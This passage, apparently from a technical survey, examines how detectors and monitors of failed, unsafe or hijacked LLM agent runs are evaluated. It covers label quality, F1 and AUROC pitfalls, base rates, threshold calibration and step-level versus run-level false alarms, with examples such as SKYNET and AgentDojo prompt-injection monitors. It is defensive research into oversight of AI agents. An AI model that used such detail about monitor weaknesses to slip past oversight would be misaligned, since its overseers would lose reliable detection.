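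Successful runs from the same agents could serve as normal examples, but someone would have to check them for errors as carefully as the failed runs. For TraceElephant, for example, Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs, of which 160 succeeded. If 36.9% of the successful runs contained errors, as in the research runs, and all of them were labeled normal, a perfect detector would appear to have a false-positive rate of 36.9%.

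*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* takes this approach with the Traverse dataset. It contains long runs with natural failures, where people verified the position of the first mistake in each, and runs that are correct throughout. The detector must therefore decide whether a run contains a mistake before it names a step.

### Labels made by a language model

Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro label 31,264 traces, then checked 300 of its labels against those of two people who hadn't seen the model's labels. The model and the people agreed on 93.3% of the 300 traces. The model flagged 45 traces as anomalous. These included all 25 that the people judged anomalous, but the other 20 were false positives.

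As with the labels in Agent-SafetyBench, such errors favour detectors that resemble the labelling model. On the 300 runs, a detector that copied DeepSeek's verdicts exactly would get an F1 of 1.0 against DeepSeek's labels. A more accurate detector that agreed perfectly with the people would flag the 25 real anomalies but not the 20 false ones, so against the same labels its recall would be 0.56 and its F1 only 0.71.

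A detector built on the model that labelled the data is likely to repeat many of that model's mistakes, though it won't copy every verdict. When In and colleagues asked models to find the failing steps, repeated answers from one model differed much less than answers from different models.

Training on a model's labels can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on DeepSeek's labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.729 on the 2,646 test runs that DeepSeek had also labelled. If the sample of 300 is representative, a detector that agreed perfectly with people would score about the same. The result therefore can't show whether the trained model detects anomalies or predicts DeepSeek's labels.

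GPT-5.4, which had no such training, scored 0.426, probably in part because it had not been given the definitions. When the prompt included a guide to the anomaly types, F1 on the 300 runs with human labels rose from 0.286 to 0.557 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.303 to 0.704 for another model, MiniMax-M3. A fair comparison has to give every detector the same definitions and score it on labels that people made independently.

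Human review of a model's suggestions only partly solves the problem. For TELBench, two language models proposed errors, which the annotation software highlighted in red. The experts could reject these proposals or mark other errors, but they could more easily overlook an error that both models had missed. *TRAJDEBUG* used suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so detectors based on those models may have an advantage on its data.

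The reviewers of Trajel were supposed to work without seeing the model's verdict, but according to the detailed protocol in *Beyond Final Answers*, the verdict was in the same file as the trace and they were told to ignore it at first. Keeping it in a separate file would have been safer.

### Natural and injected failures compared

Natural failures show which mistakes agents make on a given set of tasks and how often. They also include combinations of errors that fault injection usually avoids. In Trajel, nearly half of the anomalous runs contained more than one type of error, whereas AgentChaosBench plants one type of fault per run. After a natural error, the later steps are the agent's own, including any recovery. The normal runs also vary as real runs do, so natural data is better for estimating false alarms, provided that someone has checked the normal runs and the tasks resemble those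 in deployment. Benchmark tasks, such as questions about chiller maintenance, only approximate a company's own traffic.

Natural data covers rare faults much less well than injected data. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 50,000 runs to collect 50 cases, while an injector can produce them in little more than 50. Of the 25 anomalies in OpenClawBench's human-labelled sample of 300 runs, 20 were of one type, in which the agent continues despite signs that it lacks the means to do the task. Two of the five anomaly types didn't occur in the sample.

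To check the rare types, Liu and colleagues drew a further 140 runs, most of them because the labelling model had already assigned one of the five types. People upheld the anomaly label in 17 of 20 runs that the model had labelled as writing to an outside file too early, and in all 20 that it had labelled as ignoring an error. This sample can show how many of the model's labels are right, but not how many rare anomalies it missed, because runs it had labelled normal had little chance of being included.

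The cause of an injected fault is also more certain. The injector's log shows that the lookup at step 2 returned a stale record, even if the agent's later behaviour is open to debate. In a natural run with the same wrong payment, an annotator must work out whether the account number came from the lookup tool, the invoice or the agent, and the trace may not contain enough information to tell.

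## Scoring verdicts on whole runs

Tests of agent anomaly detectors usually report F1, precision or AUROC for verdicts on whole runs, but a detector can score high on all three and still be useless in deployment.

### F1 and the mix of runs

Take a detector that ignores the trace and flags each run at random with probability q. On average, its recall is q and its precision is π, the share of test runs that are anomalous. Its F1 is then about

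F1 = 2πq / (π + q)

which rises with q. The best detector of this kind therefore flags everything (q = 1) and gets

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that when a classifier gives every example the same score, calling all of them positive maximises the expected F1. A tester who picks a weak detector's threshold to maximise F1 may therefore end up flagging nearly every run.

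Zhang and colleagues tested SKYNET on 808 anomalous and 562 normal runs, so π, the share of anomalous runs, is 0.59, and a detector that flags every run gets an F1 of 0.74. Five of their six baselines, all published detectors, scored lower than that.

| Detector | Anomalous runs caught (of 808) | False alarms (of 562) | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | 722 | 5 | 0.94 |
| F-GAE | 702 | 12 | 0.90 |
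| Flag everything | 808 | 562 | 0.74 |
| TraceAegis | 472 | 19 | 0.67 |
| GUARDIAN | 402 | 1 | 0.66 |
| CoLA | 375 | 33 | 0.62 |
| TopoGCL | 345 | 27 | 0.58 |
| GuardAgent | 90 | 5 | 0.20 |

The counts are calculated from the published recall and false-positive rates. For F-GAE and TraceAegis, these counts don't match the published precision, and they give F1 scores of 0.92 for F-GAE and 0.73 for TraceAegis. TraceAegis's recalculated F1 is still slightly lower than the score from flagging every run.

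A low F1 doesn't make these five detectors worse than a program that flags every run. GUARDIAN caught half of the anomalous runs with a single false alarm, a result many companies would welcome. F1 penalizes missed anomalies and false alarms equally. When most runs are anomalous, a cautious detector has far more chances to miss an anomaly than to raise a false alarm.

In HINTBench, 430 of the 596 runs are anomalous, so a detector that flags every run gets an F1 score of 0.84. On the 536 synthetic runs used for the main results, it would get 0.855. Seven of the 13 general language models that Wang and colleagues tested scored below 0.855, as did all six guard models, which are trained to judge safety.

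Claude Opus 4.6 and a guard model called AgentDoG-Qwen-7B both had an F1 of 0.843 on those runs. But their published accuracy and F1 on the normal class imply that Opus wrongly flagged 16 of the 136 normal runs, and the guard model 126. Macro-F1 separates them clearly, with 0.76 for Opus and 0.48 for the guard model. Flagging every run would score 0.43. Macro-F1 still changes with the mix of runs, so testers can't compare its values across datasets.

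A prompted judge can flag nearly every run even if nobody intended it to. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a language model whether customer-service agents had succeeded in 660 runs, 596 of which were failures. The model labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Its F1 must therefore have been at least 0.94, but its failure probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.43).

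*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores detectors by their detection rate on faulty runs minus their false-alarm rate on clean ones, rather than by F1. Its test has 637 pairs, each with a faulty run and a clean run from the same episode. A detector that flags every run or no runs scores zero, and the score doesn't depend on the proportion of faulty runs. However, it weights the two rates equally, so a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate scores 0.80, the same as one with 80% recall and no false alarms. If one run in 100 is anomalous, only about 8% of the first detector's alarms are real, compared with all of the second's.

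### Precision when anomalies are rare

Precision in deployment follows from three numbers: recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π. Out of N runs, πN are anomalous and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N runs are normal and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The same relation is easier to use as odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a run is anomalous are π / (1 − π), and an alarm multiplies them by r / f. For SKYNET, with a recall of 89.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.89%, that factor is about 100.

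| Share of runs that are anomalous | True alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (the test set) | 52,700 | 365 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 894 | 881 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89 | 889 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row. The ranking of detectors can also change with the anomaly rate. At one anomaly in 1,000 runs, GUARDIAN's F1 would be 0.30 and SKYNET's 0.17, the reverse of their order on the test set. However, GUARDIAN's false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm.

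Computer security researchers first applied this argument to intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only two records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If a detector caught all of these records and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Lowering recall from 100% to 70% at the stricter rate reduces precision only from 66% to 58%, so precision here depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall.

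Axelsson also considered how many false alarms people tolerate. No one had studied this for intrusion detection, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

Evaluations of agent detectors still rarely account for base rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations. In the test sets with both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied this share. In their own experiment, a simple classifier with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one.

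The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in deployment, but the false-positive rate depends on the mix of normal runs. The classifier flagged 12% of ordinary normal runs and 39% of "hard negatives", normal runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the normal runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false-positive rate for each class of normal run. A company whose agents often do security work or change permissions can then see which rate applies to it.

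Snowflake, a cloud data company, had this problem with its own traffic. In October 2026, it published a review of 610 internal agent sessions that its detector for dangerous activity had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21, left two as candidates, marked 26 as needing more context and found that the other 561 were authorised work, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unresolved case turned out to be real. These are the company's own figures, and it says they don't represent accuracy in production. Reviewers saw only flagged sessions, so the figures don't measure how many dangerous sessions the detector missed or what share of normal sessions it flagged. Nor do they necessarily mean that the detector is poor, because a detector whose alarms multiplied the odds of a session being dangerous by 100, as SKYNET's do, would have the same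 precision if about one session in 2,800 were dangerous.

Testers who don't know the base rate can publish precision at several possible rates, such as one in 20, one in 100 and one in 1,000. Naagarajan and Streif did this for a detector that combined an agent's internal activity, its text and its tool errors. On a test set where 87% of the runs were failures, the detector's precision was 0.98 at a false-positive rate of about 10%. Precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs were failures, and 0.06 if 1% were. They suggest using the detector to decide which runs people should review first.

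### Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget

A company can usually say how many false alarms it can handle, so it needs to know the detector's recall when it raises no more than that many. With 10,000 normal runs a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 100 false alarms a day. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that just over half of respondents to a survey by the security company Abnormal AI needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. Dismissing a false alarm is probably quicker, but even at half an hour each, 100 of them take 50 hours of work a day.

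AUROC doesn't provide this number, because it averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Two imaginary detectors show how far apart the measures can be:

- Detector A gives 60% of anomalous runs a higher score than any normal run. It can't tell the other 40% from normal runs at all.
- Detector B places every anomalous run among the highest-scoring 10% of normal runs, but within that group the order is random.

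Detector A ranks an anomalous run above a normal one with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, so its AUROC is 0.80. Detector B's AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. If both thresholds are set so that 1% of normal runs exceed them, detector A catches 60% of the anomalous runs, while detector B catches 10% because only a tenth of its top group lies above the threshold. At a false positive rate of 10%, detector B catches all the anomalous runs and detector A catches only 64%. The better choice therefore depends on the allowed false positive rate, and AUROC doesn't show the rate at which the order changes.

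Such reversals also happen with real detectors. Abbasi and colleagues compared a language model that checked each action against the user's request with a simple classifier that used ten features, such as the length of the run. The language model had a higher AUROC (0.856 compared with 0.830). They also calculated average precision, which averages precision over the levels of recall, for a 1% attack rate. This measure depends mostly on the highest-scoring runs, and the classifier scored higher on it (0.098 compared with 0.048).

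Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied monitors that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict whether it will refuse a request. Training a monitor specifically for low false-positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms, at a threshold set for a 10% false-positive budget. This result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already inspected. A similar attempt for a 5% budget lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

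The two measures often agree. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For eight of nine anomaly types, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false-positive rate at 95% recall. AUROC is a reasonable first filter, but a tester has to check recall at the intended budget before choosing between the remaining detectors.

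### Setting the threshold before the test

Measuring recall at a 1% false-positive budget requires choosing a threshold. If evaluators choose it on the test set so that exactly 1% of the normal runs exceed it, the measured false-positive rate is 1% by construction. The threshold is then fitted to the quirks of those runs, and no others remain to show how it performs on new ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports recall under false-positive ceilings of 1%, 5% and 10%, with thresholds chosen this way. One of its detectors reached a recall of 0.936 under the 5% ceiling. With 1,140 normal sessions, the resulting error is probably small at 5%, but at 1% only about 11 sessions determine the threshold.

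The solution is to divide the normal runs into three groups. The detector learns from the first, and the tester sets the threshold on the second and measures the false-positive rate on the third. A detector often gives lower anomaly scores to runs it has learned from, so a threshold set on the first group would be too low.

The second group has to be large enough for the budget. Suppose the tester uses its highest score as the threshold. More than a share α of future normal runs will exceed this threshold only if all m runs in the group happened to come from the lower-scoring 1 − α of normal runs, which has a probability of at most (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability below 5%, the tester needs

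m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 independent normal runs for a 5% budget and 299 for a 1% budget. With more runs, the tester can set the threshold at the second-highest score or a lower one, which raises recall. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 independent normal cases, too few to support even a 10% budget, so the procedure set no threshold. Gao didn't count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

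The calculation also assumes that future runs resemble those used to set the threshold. Gao's test on AgentDojo used 100 normal cases to set a threshold meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, but the monitor then raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If both sets had come from the same source, a result this bad would occur about twice in 1,000 tests.

A threshold can also be stricter than the false-positive budget requires. A second monitor in that test had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts at a task. At its threshold for a 5% budget, it raised no false alarms, but it also caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attack at least once. A test should therefore report the actual false-positive rate alongside the intended one.

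### How many normal runs a test needs

SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.89% comes from five false alarms in 562 runs, and another sample of 562 could easily have produced three or nine. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.1%. Rates below this range would produce five or more false alarms less than 2.5% of the time, and rates above it would produce five or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

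Precision varies widely across this range. If one run in 100 is anomalous, SKYNET's precision could be anywhere from about 30% to 76%, even if its recall is exactly 89.4%, and the 50% calculated earlier is near the middle.

Smaller tests give very imprecise estimates of the false alarm rate. AgentChaosBench has only 25 normal runs, so a detector that wrongly flagged three of them would have a measured rate of 12%, with an interval from about 3% to 31%. Naagarajan and Streif's detector raised two false alarms in 21 successful runs, which is compatible with rates from 1% to 30%. Its projected precision of 0.25 at a 5% failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.74.

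If a detector's true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent normal runs is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this chance falls to 5% at n = 299, so claiming a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 normal runs with no false alarms. For other low rates, n is about 3/p, which gives 3,000 runs for a claim of under 0.1%. If false alarms do occur, a claim of under 1% takes about 470 runs with one false alarm and about 1,050 with five.

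A company can often get such numbers from its own traffic, since most of its runs are normal, but it still has to check the runs the detector flags because some may be real anomalies. Anomalous runs are harder to collect, but a small error in recall has less effect on precision when anomalies are rare. A test with a fixed labelling budget should therefore usually include more normal than anomalous runs.

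### Runs that share a task

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Many tests run the same task repeatedly, with different models, attacks or random choices, and a detector that wrongly flags one run of an unusual task is likely to flag the others too. Suppose a test has 300 normal runs, ten for each of 30 tasks, and no false alarms. If all ten runs of a task always get the same verdict, the test has only 30 independent observations. It then supports a claim that the false alarm rate is under 10%, rather than the under 1% that 300 independent runs would support.

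Resampling by task accounts for this. For a test with 30 tasks, the tester draws 30 at random, allowing repeats, and takes all the runs of each task drawn. The tester then calculates recall, the false-positive rate or any other measure on these runs, and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Drawing individual runs instead would treat runs of the same task as independent and make the interval too narrow.

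Abbasi and colleagues used this method on 2,686 recorded AgentDojo runs, which share only 117 tasks. One language-model monitor flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the normal ones, which gives a precision of 0.32 at a 2% attack rate. Even with thousands of runs, the interval for precision ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. To compare two detectors, the tester should apply both to the same resampled tasks and calculate an interval for the difference, since some tasks are hard for both.

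Resampling fails if there are no false alarms, because every new set also has none and the interval shrinks to zero width. The tester can then use the exact formula, with the number of tasks instead of the number of runs to be cautious.

### Results for each type of fault

Overall recall depends on the mix of anomalies as well as on the detector. The 808 anomalous runs in the SKYNET test come from three collections. The detector caught all 311 from two of them and 82.7% of the 497 from ATBench, for an overall recall of 89.4%. Without the two easier collections, its recall would have been seven points lower at the same threshold.

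Within ATBench, recall ranged from 74% for indirect prompt injections, where the malicious instruction arrives in material the agent reads, to 100% for malicious tools. A company worried mainly about hidden instructions in invoices should expect recall closer to 74%.

Recall for each failure type needs its own confidence interval, because some types have very few cases. SKYNET caught every run in all 17 failure types from AgentErrorBench, one of the easier collections, but two of those types had only one run each. Catching one run out of one is compatible with any true recall above 2.5%. Catching four out of four supports only a claim of at least 40% recall, while catching 46 out of 46, as SKYNET did for inefficient plans, supports a claim of at least 92%.

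Precision and F1 for a single fault type are misleading when all types share the same normal runs. Zhang and colleagues report a precision of 17% for the "invalid action" type and 90% for inefficient plans, although the detector caught every run of both types. The precisions differ because they counted the same five false alarms alongside one invalid-action run and 46 inefficient-plan runs. A clearer table would give the number of runs and the recall for each fault type, and one false-positive rate for all types.

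## Comparing step-level and workflow-level detectors fairly

A false-positive rate of 1% means one false alarm per 100 normal steps for a step-level detector, but one per 100 normal runs for a workflow-level detector. In a run of 50 steps, the step-level detector has 50 chances to raise a false alarm. Comparing the two detectors' recall at the same 1% rate therefore allows the step-level detector far more false alarms per run, which usually makes it look better than it is.

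### From a step rate to a run rate

Suppose a run counts as flagged if the detector flags any of its steps. Let a be the false-positive rate per step and n the number of steps. If false alarms on different steps are independent, a normal run passes without a flag with probability (1 − a)^n, so the false-positive rate per run is

1 − (1 − a)^n

At 1% per step, this gives 7.7% for the eight-step invoice run and 39.5% for a run of 50 steps. A company with 10,000 normal 50-step runs a day would get about 3,950 false alarms instead of 100. Solving for a gives the step rate needed to reach a chosen run rate R:

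a = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

To keep R at 1% over 50 steps, the detector can wrongly flag only about 0.02% of normal steps, or one in 5,000.

False alarms are rarely independent, however. Gao gives limits that hold without that assumption: the run rate is at least a and at most n × a. For 50 steps at 1%, it can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if the detector flags every step in a few runs and none in the others, and 50% if no run has more than one false alarm. Testing on more steps doesn't narrow this range, because the step rate doesn't show which runs the flags fall in, so the tester has to count flagged runs.

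### False alarms per output and per task

Liu's re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors includes both rates, so it can be used to test the formula. The 339 normal tool results from AgentDojo came from 97 tasks, an average of 3.5 per task. Liu counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of its results. The table compares the measured share of stopped tasks with the share expected at 3.5 results per task if flags were independent.

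| Detector | Normal results flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |

(PIGuard's 20% false-positive rate in the earlier discussion of this study comes from a different selection of AgentDojo results.)

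The formula is roughly right, but it overestimates the share of tasks that PIGuard stops by about 11 percentage points, possibly because tasks differ in length. A detector can stop a task only once, so each additional result raises the chance of a stop by less than the one before. A mixture of short and long tasks therefore has fewer stops than the same number of tasks of average length. If half the tasks had one result and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but assuming independence, PIGuard would stop 58.6% of them.

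The other reason is that false alarms cluster within workflows. PIGuard gives the harmless confirmation "Password updated." the highest possible score, 1.00. A detector that makes this mistake on one tool's output will probably repeat it each time the tool appears in a task, but the workflow still counts as only one false alarm.

Task length can't explain the differences between detectors, because they were all run on the same tasks. ProtectAI v2, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1 flag nearly the same share of results but stop between 54% and 69% of tasks, so their false alarms must be spread differently across tasks. The spread can also change between benchmarks. On AgentDojo, ProtectAI v1's 12 false alarms fell in 12 different tasks, the most that 12 false alarms can stop. On τ-bench, it flagged 5.1% of results but stopped only 6.8% of tasks, compared with the 11.2% expected if false alarms were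 independent.

### Turning step scores into a verdict on the run

Flagging a run at its first flagged step is the same as comparing the run's highest step score with the threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm this way: a safe sequence counts as one if any of its steps crosses the line. The tester can also add up the scores, or accumulate evidence with a method such as CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". CUSUM keeps a running total W, which starts at zero. At each step t it adds the step's score s and subtracts a fixed allowance k, but never lets the total fall below zero:

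W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + s_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold. The allowance cancels out isolated small deviations, while persistent ones build up. The table applies the three rules to made-up scores for three eight-step runs, with k = 0.5.

| Run | Step scores | Maximum | Sum | Highest CUSUM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with small fluctuations | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
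| One very unusual step | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Gradual departure from the task | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 | 3.0 |

The maximum misses the gradual departure, and the sum can't distinguish the run with one bad step from the normal run. CUSUM separates both abnormal runs from the normal one here, but it needs time when individual deviations are small.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares two detectors on 1,002 injected failures. One predicts each step from the earlier ones and accumulates its prediction errors with CUSUM. The other has no memory and measures how far each step lies from normal steps. The accumulating detector caught more failures, and its lead grew from 9 percentage points when at most three steps followed the onset to 40 points when at least nine did. The two detectors also score individual steps differently,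 so accumulation may account for only part of the gap.

Schirmer and colleagues isolated the effect of the rule that turns step scores into an alarm by giving every monitor the same step scores and calibration data. They compared a plain threshold with monitors that accumulate evidence in a statistical test. They tested the monitors on written solutions to mathematics problems, conversations and single answers, not on agents with tools. The plain threshold caught more unsafe sequences in one collection of harmful answers, while an accumulating monitor caught more in a collection of hostile conversations. Comparisons should therefore test each step-level detector with at least two rules. Otherwise, a step-level detector may lose to a workflow-level detector because of a poor rule, even though its step scores contain the necessary information.

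Most of these rules also react to length. Suppose normal runs have 20 steps and failed runs have 48. A detector that flags 1% of all steps at random would flag at least one step in 18% of the normal runs and 38% of the failed ones, a difference due only to length. This ratio is realistic, since failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones in *CURA*'s experiments on 361 desktop computer tasks (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026). In those experiments, just counting the tokens an agent had written separated failed from successful runs with an AUROC of 0.80.

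### Setting the threshold on whole normal runs

A tester can avoid the formula by setting the threshold on whole runs. For each normal run in a calibration set, the tester records the detector's highest value at any step. For a budget of 5%, the threshold is the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. The detector flags a run exactly when the run's highest value exceeds the threshold, so the procedure accounts for different run lengths and clustered flags. It also works for CUSUM, using the highest value of W in each run. Dubey and Gao both set thresholds this way.

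The number of runs limits how strict the budget can be. A set of 300 normal runs with 50 steps each has 15,000 step scores but only 300 maximum scores, one per run, which is barely enough to support a 1% budget with 95% confidence.

Kumar and colleagues used a closely related procedure to compare three ways of triggering an alarm. Their detector, CURA, uses CUSUM to accumulate six signals, including unusual changes on the screen and phrases such as "not working". Another trigger accumulates only token counts, and the simplest fires when the run reaches a certain length. They calibrated all three thresholds on successful runs for the same false-alarm budget per run.

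| False-alarm budget per run | Recall, CURA | Recall, tokens only | Recall, run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The token count is slightly ahead at the strictest budget, and CURA is ahead at the other two. The test has 71 failures, so CURA's seven-point lead at the 10% budget amounts to about five runs. But the comparison is slightly unfair to CURA, because it was scored on held-out runs, while the simpler triggers were scored on the same runs used to set their thresholds. If Kumar and colleagues had left out the simple triggers, readers could have credited all of CURA's 41% to its more elaborate signals.

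If normal scores rise during a run, a single threshold for all steps can miss early anomalies, because the late steps determine the threshold and an early anomaly has to be extreme to cross it. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which studies robot failures, uses a threshold that changes from step to step. It estimates the normal course of the scores from some successful runs, then records the largest deviation from that course in each of the remaining successful runs. *Dream2Discern* (2026) ranks each score among the normal scores at the same step and sets the threshold using the highest rank in each successful run. It uses the same runs for the ranking and the threshold, and acknowledges that its 5% level is therefore nominal and not guaranteed.

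Calibrating on runs can also show that a detector is unusable at the chosen false-alarm budget. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for 48 trained monitors to allow false alarms on 10% of runs, and 25 of the monitors raised no alarm on any test run. These monitors sort each prefix of a run into one of a limited number of risk states. Successful runs reached the riskiest state so often that a threshold low enough to include it would have exceeded the budget. On another benchmark, one configuration caught 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. A test that allowed false alarms on 10% of steps instead of 10% of runs might have hidden the difference between this configuration and the monitors that raised no alarms.

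### Getting a step from a workflow-level detector

A tester can also make a workflow-level detector work step by step. The detector scores the prefix after step 1, then the prefix after step 2, and so on, and the first prefix above the threshold gives the step of the alarm. (Whether that step is the right one is a separate matter of timing and localisation.)

With rescoring, the detector again has repeated chances to raise a false alarm. A threshold that keeps false alarms at 1% on finished runs may allow many more when the detector judges 50 prefixes of each run. The tester therefore needs to score every prefix of the calibration runs and set the threshold using the highest score from each run. A prefix can also look abnormal just because it is incomplete. For example, after step 5 of the invoice workflow, the run contains an approval but no payment yet.

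In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how serious the problem can be for prompted judges. They had language models write 1,139 runs in which a danger builds up over several steps, and marked the first step with any sign of it. Sixteen language models then read each run as it grew and could stop it at any point. On average, they stopped 46.6% of the runs before the first sign appeared, with a range from 25% to 64%. These were false alarms, raised while the run was still normal. The rate may be lower for ordinary traffic, since every run here was heading towards a danger and the early steps may already have looked risky.

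Asking for a verdict on a prefix also changes the operating point of a judge. In HINTBench, Wang and colleagues tested models on complete runs and on prefixes that, for the unsafe runs, ended just after the first risky action. The best macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.64. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the published accuracy and F1 values make it possible to work out both error rates:

| Input | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
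|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 350 of 400 (87.5%) | 33 of 136 (24.3%) |
| Prefixes | 161 of 400 (40.3%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) |

The model missed far more of the unsafe runs but raised far fewer false alarms. It had less evidence and also flagged less readily, and macro-F1 combines the two effects. The 6.5% false-positive rate is also per prefix. In live use, the judge would evaluate a new prefix after every step, so its false-positive rate per run would be at least as high and possibly much higher.

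### SKYNET's comparison with six other detectors

Zhang and colleagues argue that anomaly detection for agents has to work at the workflow level, and they present SKYNET's results as support.

In SKYNET's graph of a run, each step is a node that records who acted, the type of action, the tool and its status. Arrows show the order of steps, delegation between agents, messages, and the flow of data between steps. One neural network, the semantic encoder, turns the recorded attributes into a vector h. Another, the structural encoder, turns the shape of the graph into a vector t, using features such as a step's number of connections and its distance from the start and end of the run.

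For training, a program makes harmless variants of each normal run, for example by swapping two independent steps, and broken variants that violate one of four regularities:

- Agents keep to their roles.
- Data comes from the expected sources.
- Every handover between agents is completed.
- Retries and loops stay within bounds.

A broken variant of the invoice run could take the bank account from the invoice instead of from the supplier's record. The encoders learn to place a run close to its harmless variants and far from the broken ones. SKYNET then joins the two lists into one, z = [h; √λ t], where λ is a weight of 1.2 for the structural part. The 150 typical patterns of normal runs have the centres c₁ to c₁₅₀, and the anomaly score of a run G is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

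S(G) = min_k ‖z(G) − c_k‖²

The 808 anomalous runs in the test come from different datasets than the 562 normal runs. The table gives recall on each collection of anomalous runs and the false-positive rate on the shared normal runs.

| Detector | Agent-SafetyBench (111 runs) | AgentErrorBench (200 runs) | ATBench (497 runs) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | 100% | 100% | 82.7% | 0.89% |
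| F-GAE | 99.1% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 2.14% |
| TraceAegis | 96.4% | 94.5% | 34.6% | 3.38% |
| GUARDIAN | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 0.18% |
| TopoGCL | 98.2% | 86.0% | 12.9% | 4.80% |
| CoLA | 100% | 7.0% | 50.3% | 5.87% |
| GuardAgent | 8.1% | 0% | 16.3% | 0.89% |

SKYNET is the only detector here with high recall on all three collections and a false-positive rate below 1%. F-GAE comes close, but its published results are inconsistent. Its recall of 86.9% on all 808 runs means it caught 702, while the figures for the three collections add up to 726. If the second figure is right, F-GAE caught four more runs than SKYNET but raised 12 false alarms to SKYNET's five.

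The comparison controls for several differences between the detectors. All of them judge the same finished runs, and the baselines train on the same normal runs. Zhang and colleagues also removed raw text from the graph-based baselines' inputs and adjusted for graph size, to keep these baselines from relying on superficial features.

However, SKYNET's threshold is set for a target of less than 1% false alarms, while each baseline's is tuned to balance its errors. If every detector were held to 1% false alarms, F-GAE, TraceAegis, TopoGCL and CoLA would lose some recall. GUARDIAN, with one false alarm in 562 runs, could use a lower threshold and might gain some. Zhang and colleagues also publish curves of recall against the false-positive rate, which don't depend on the chosen thresholds, and report that SKYNET leads at low false-positive rates on every collection. But on Agent-SafetyBench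 and AgentErrorBench it can at best tie with GUARDIAN, which already catches every anomalous run there with a single false alarm. A table of all seven detectors' recall at a 1% false-positive rate would settle the remaining comparisons.

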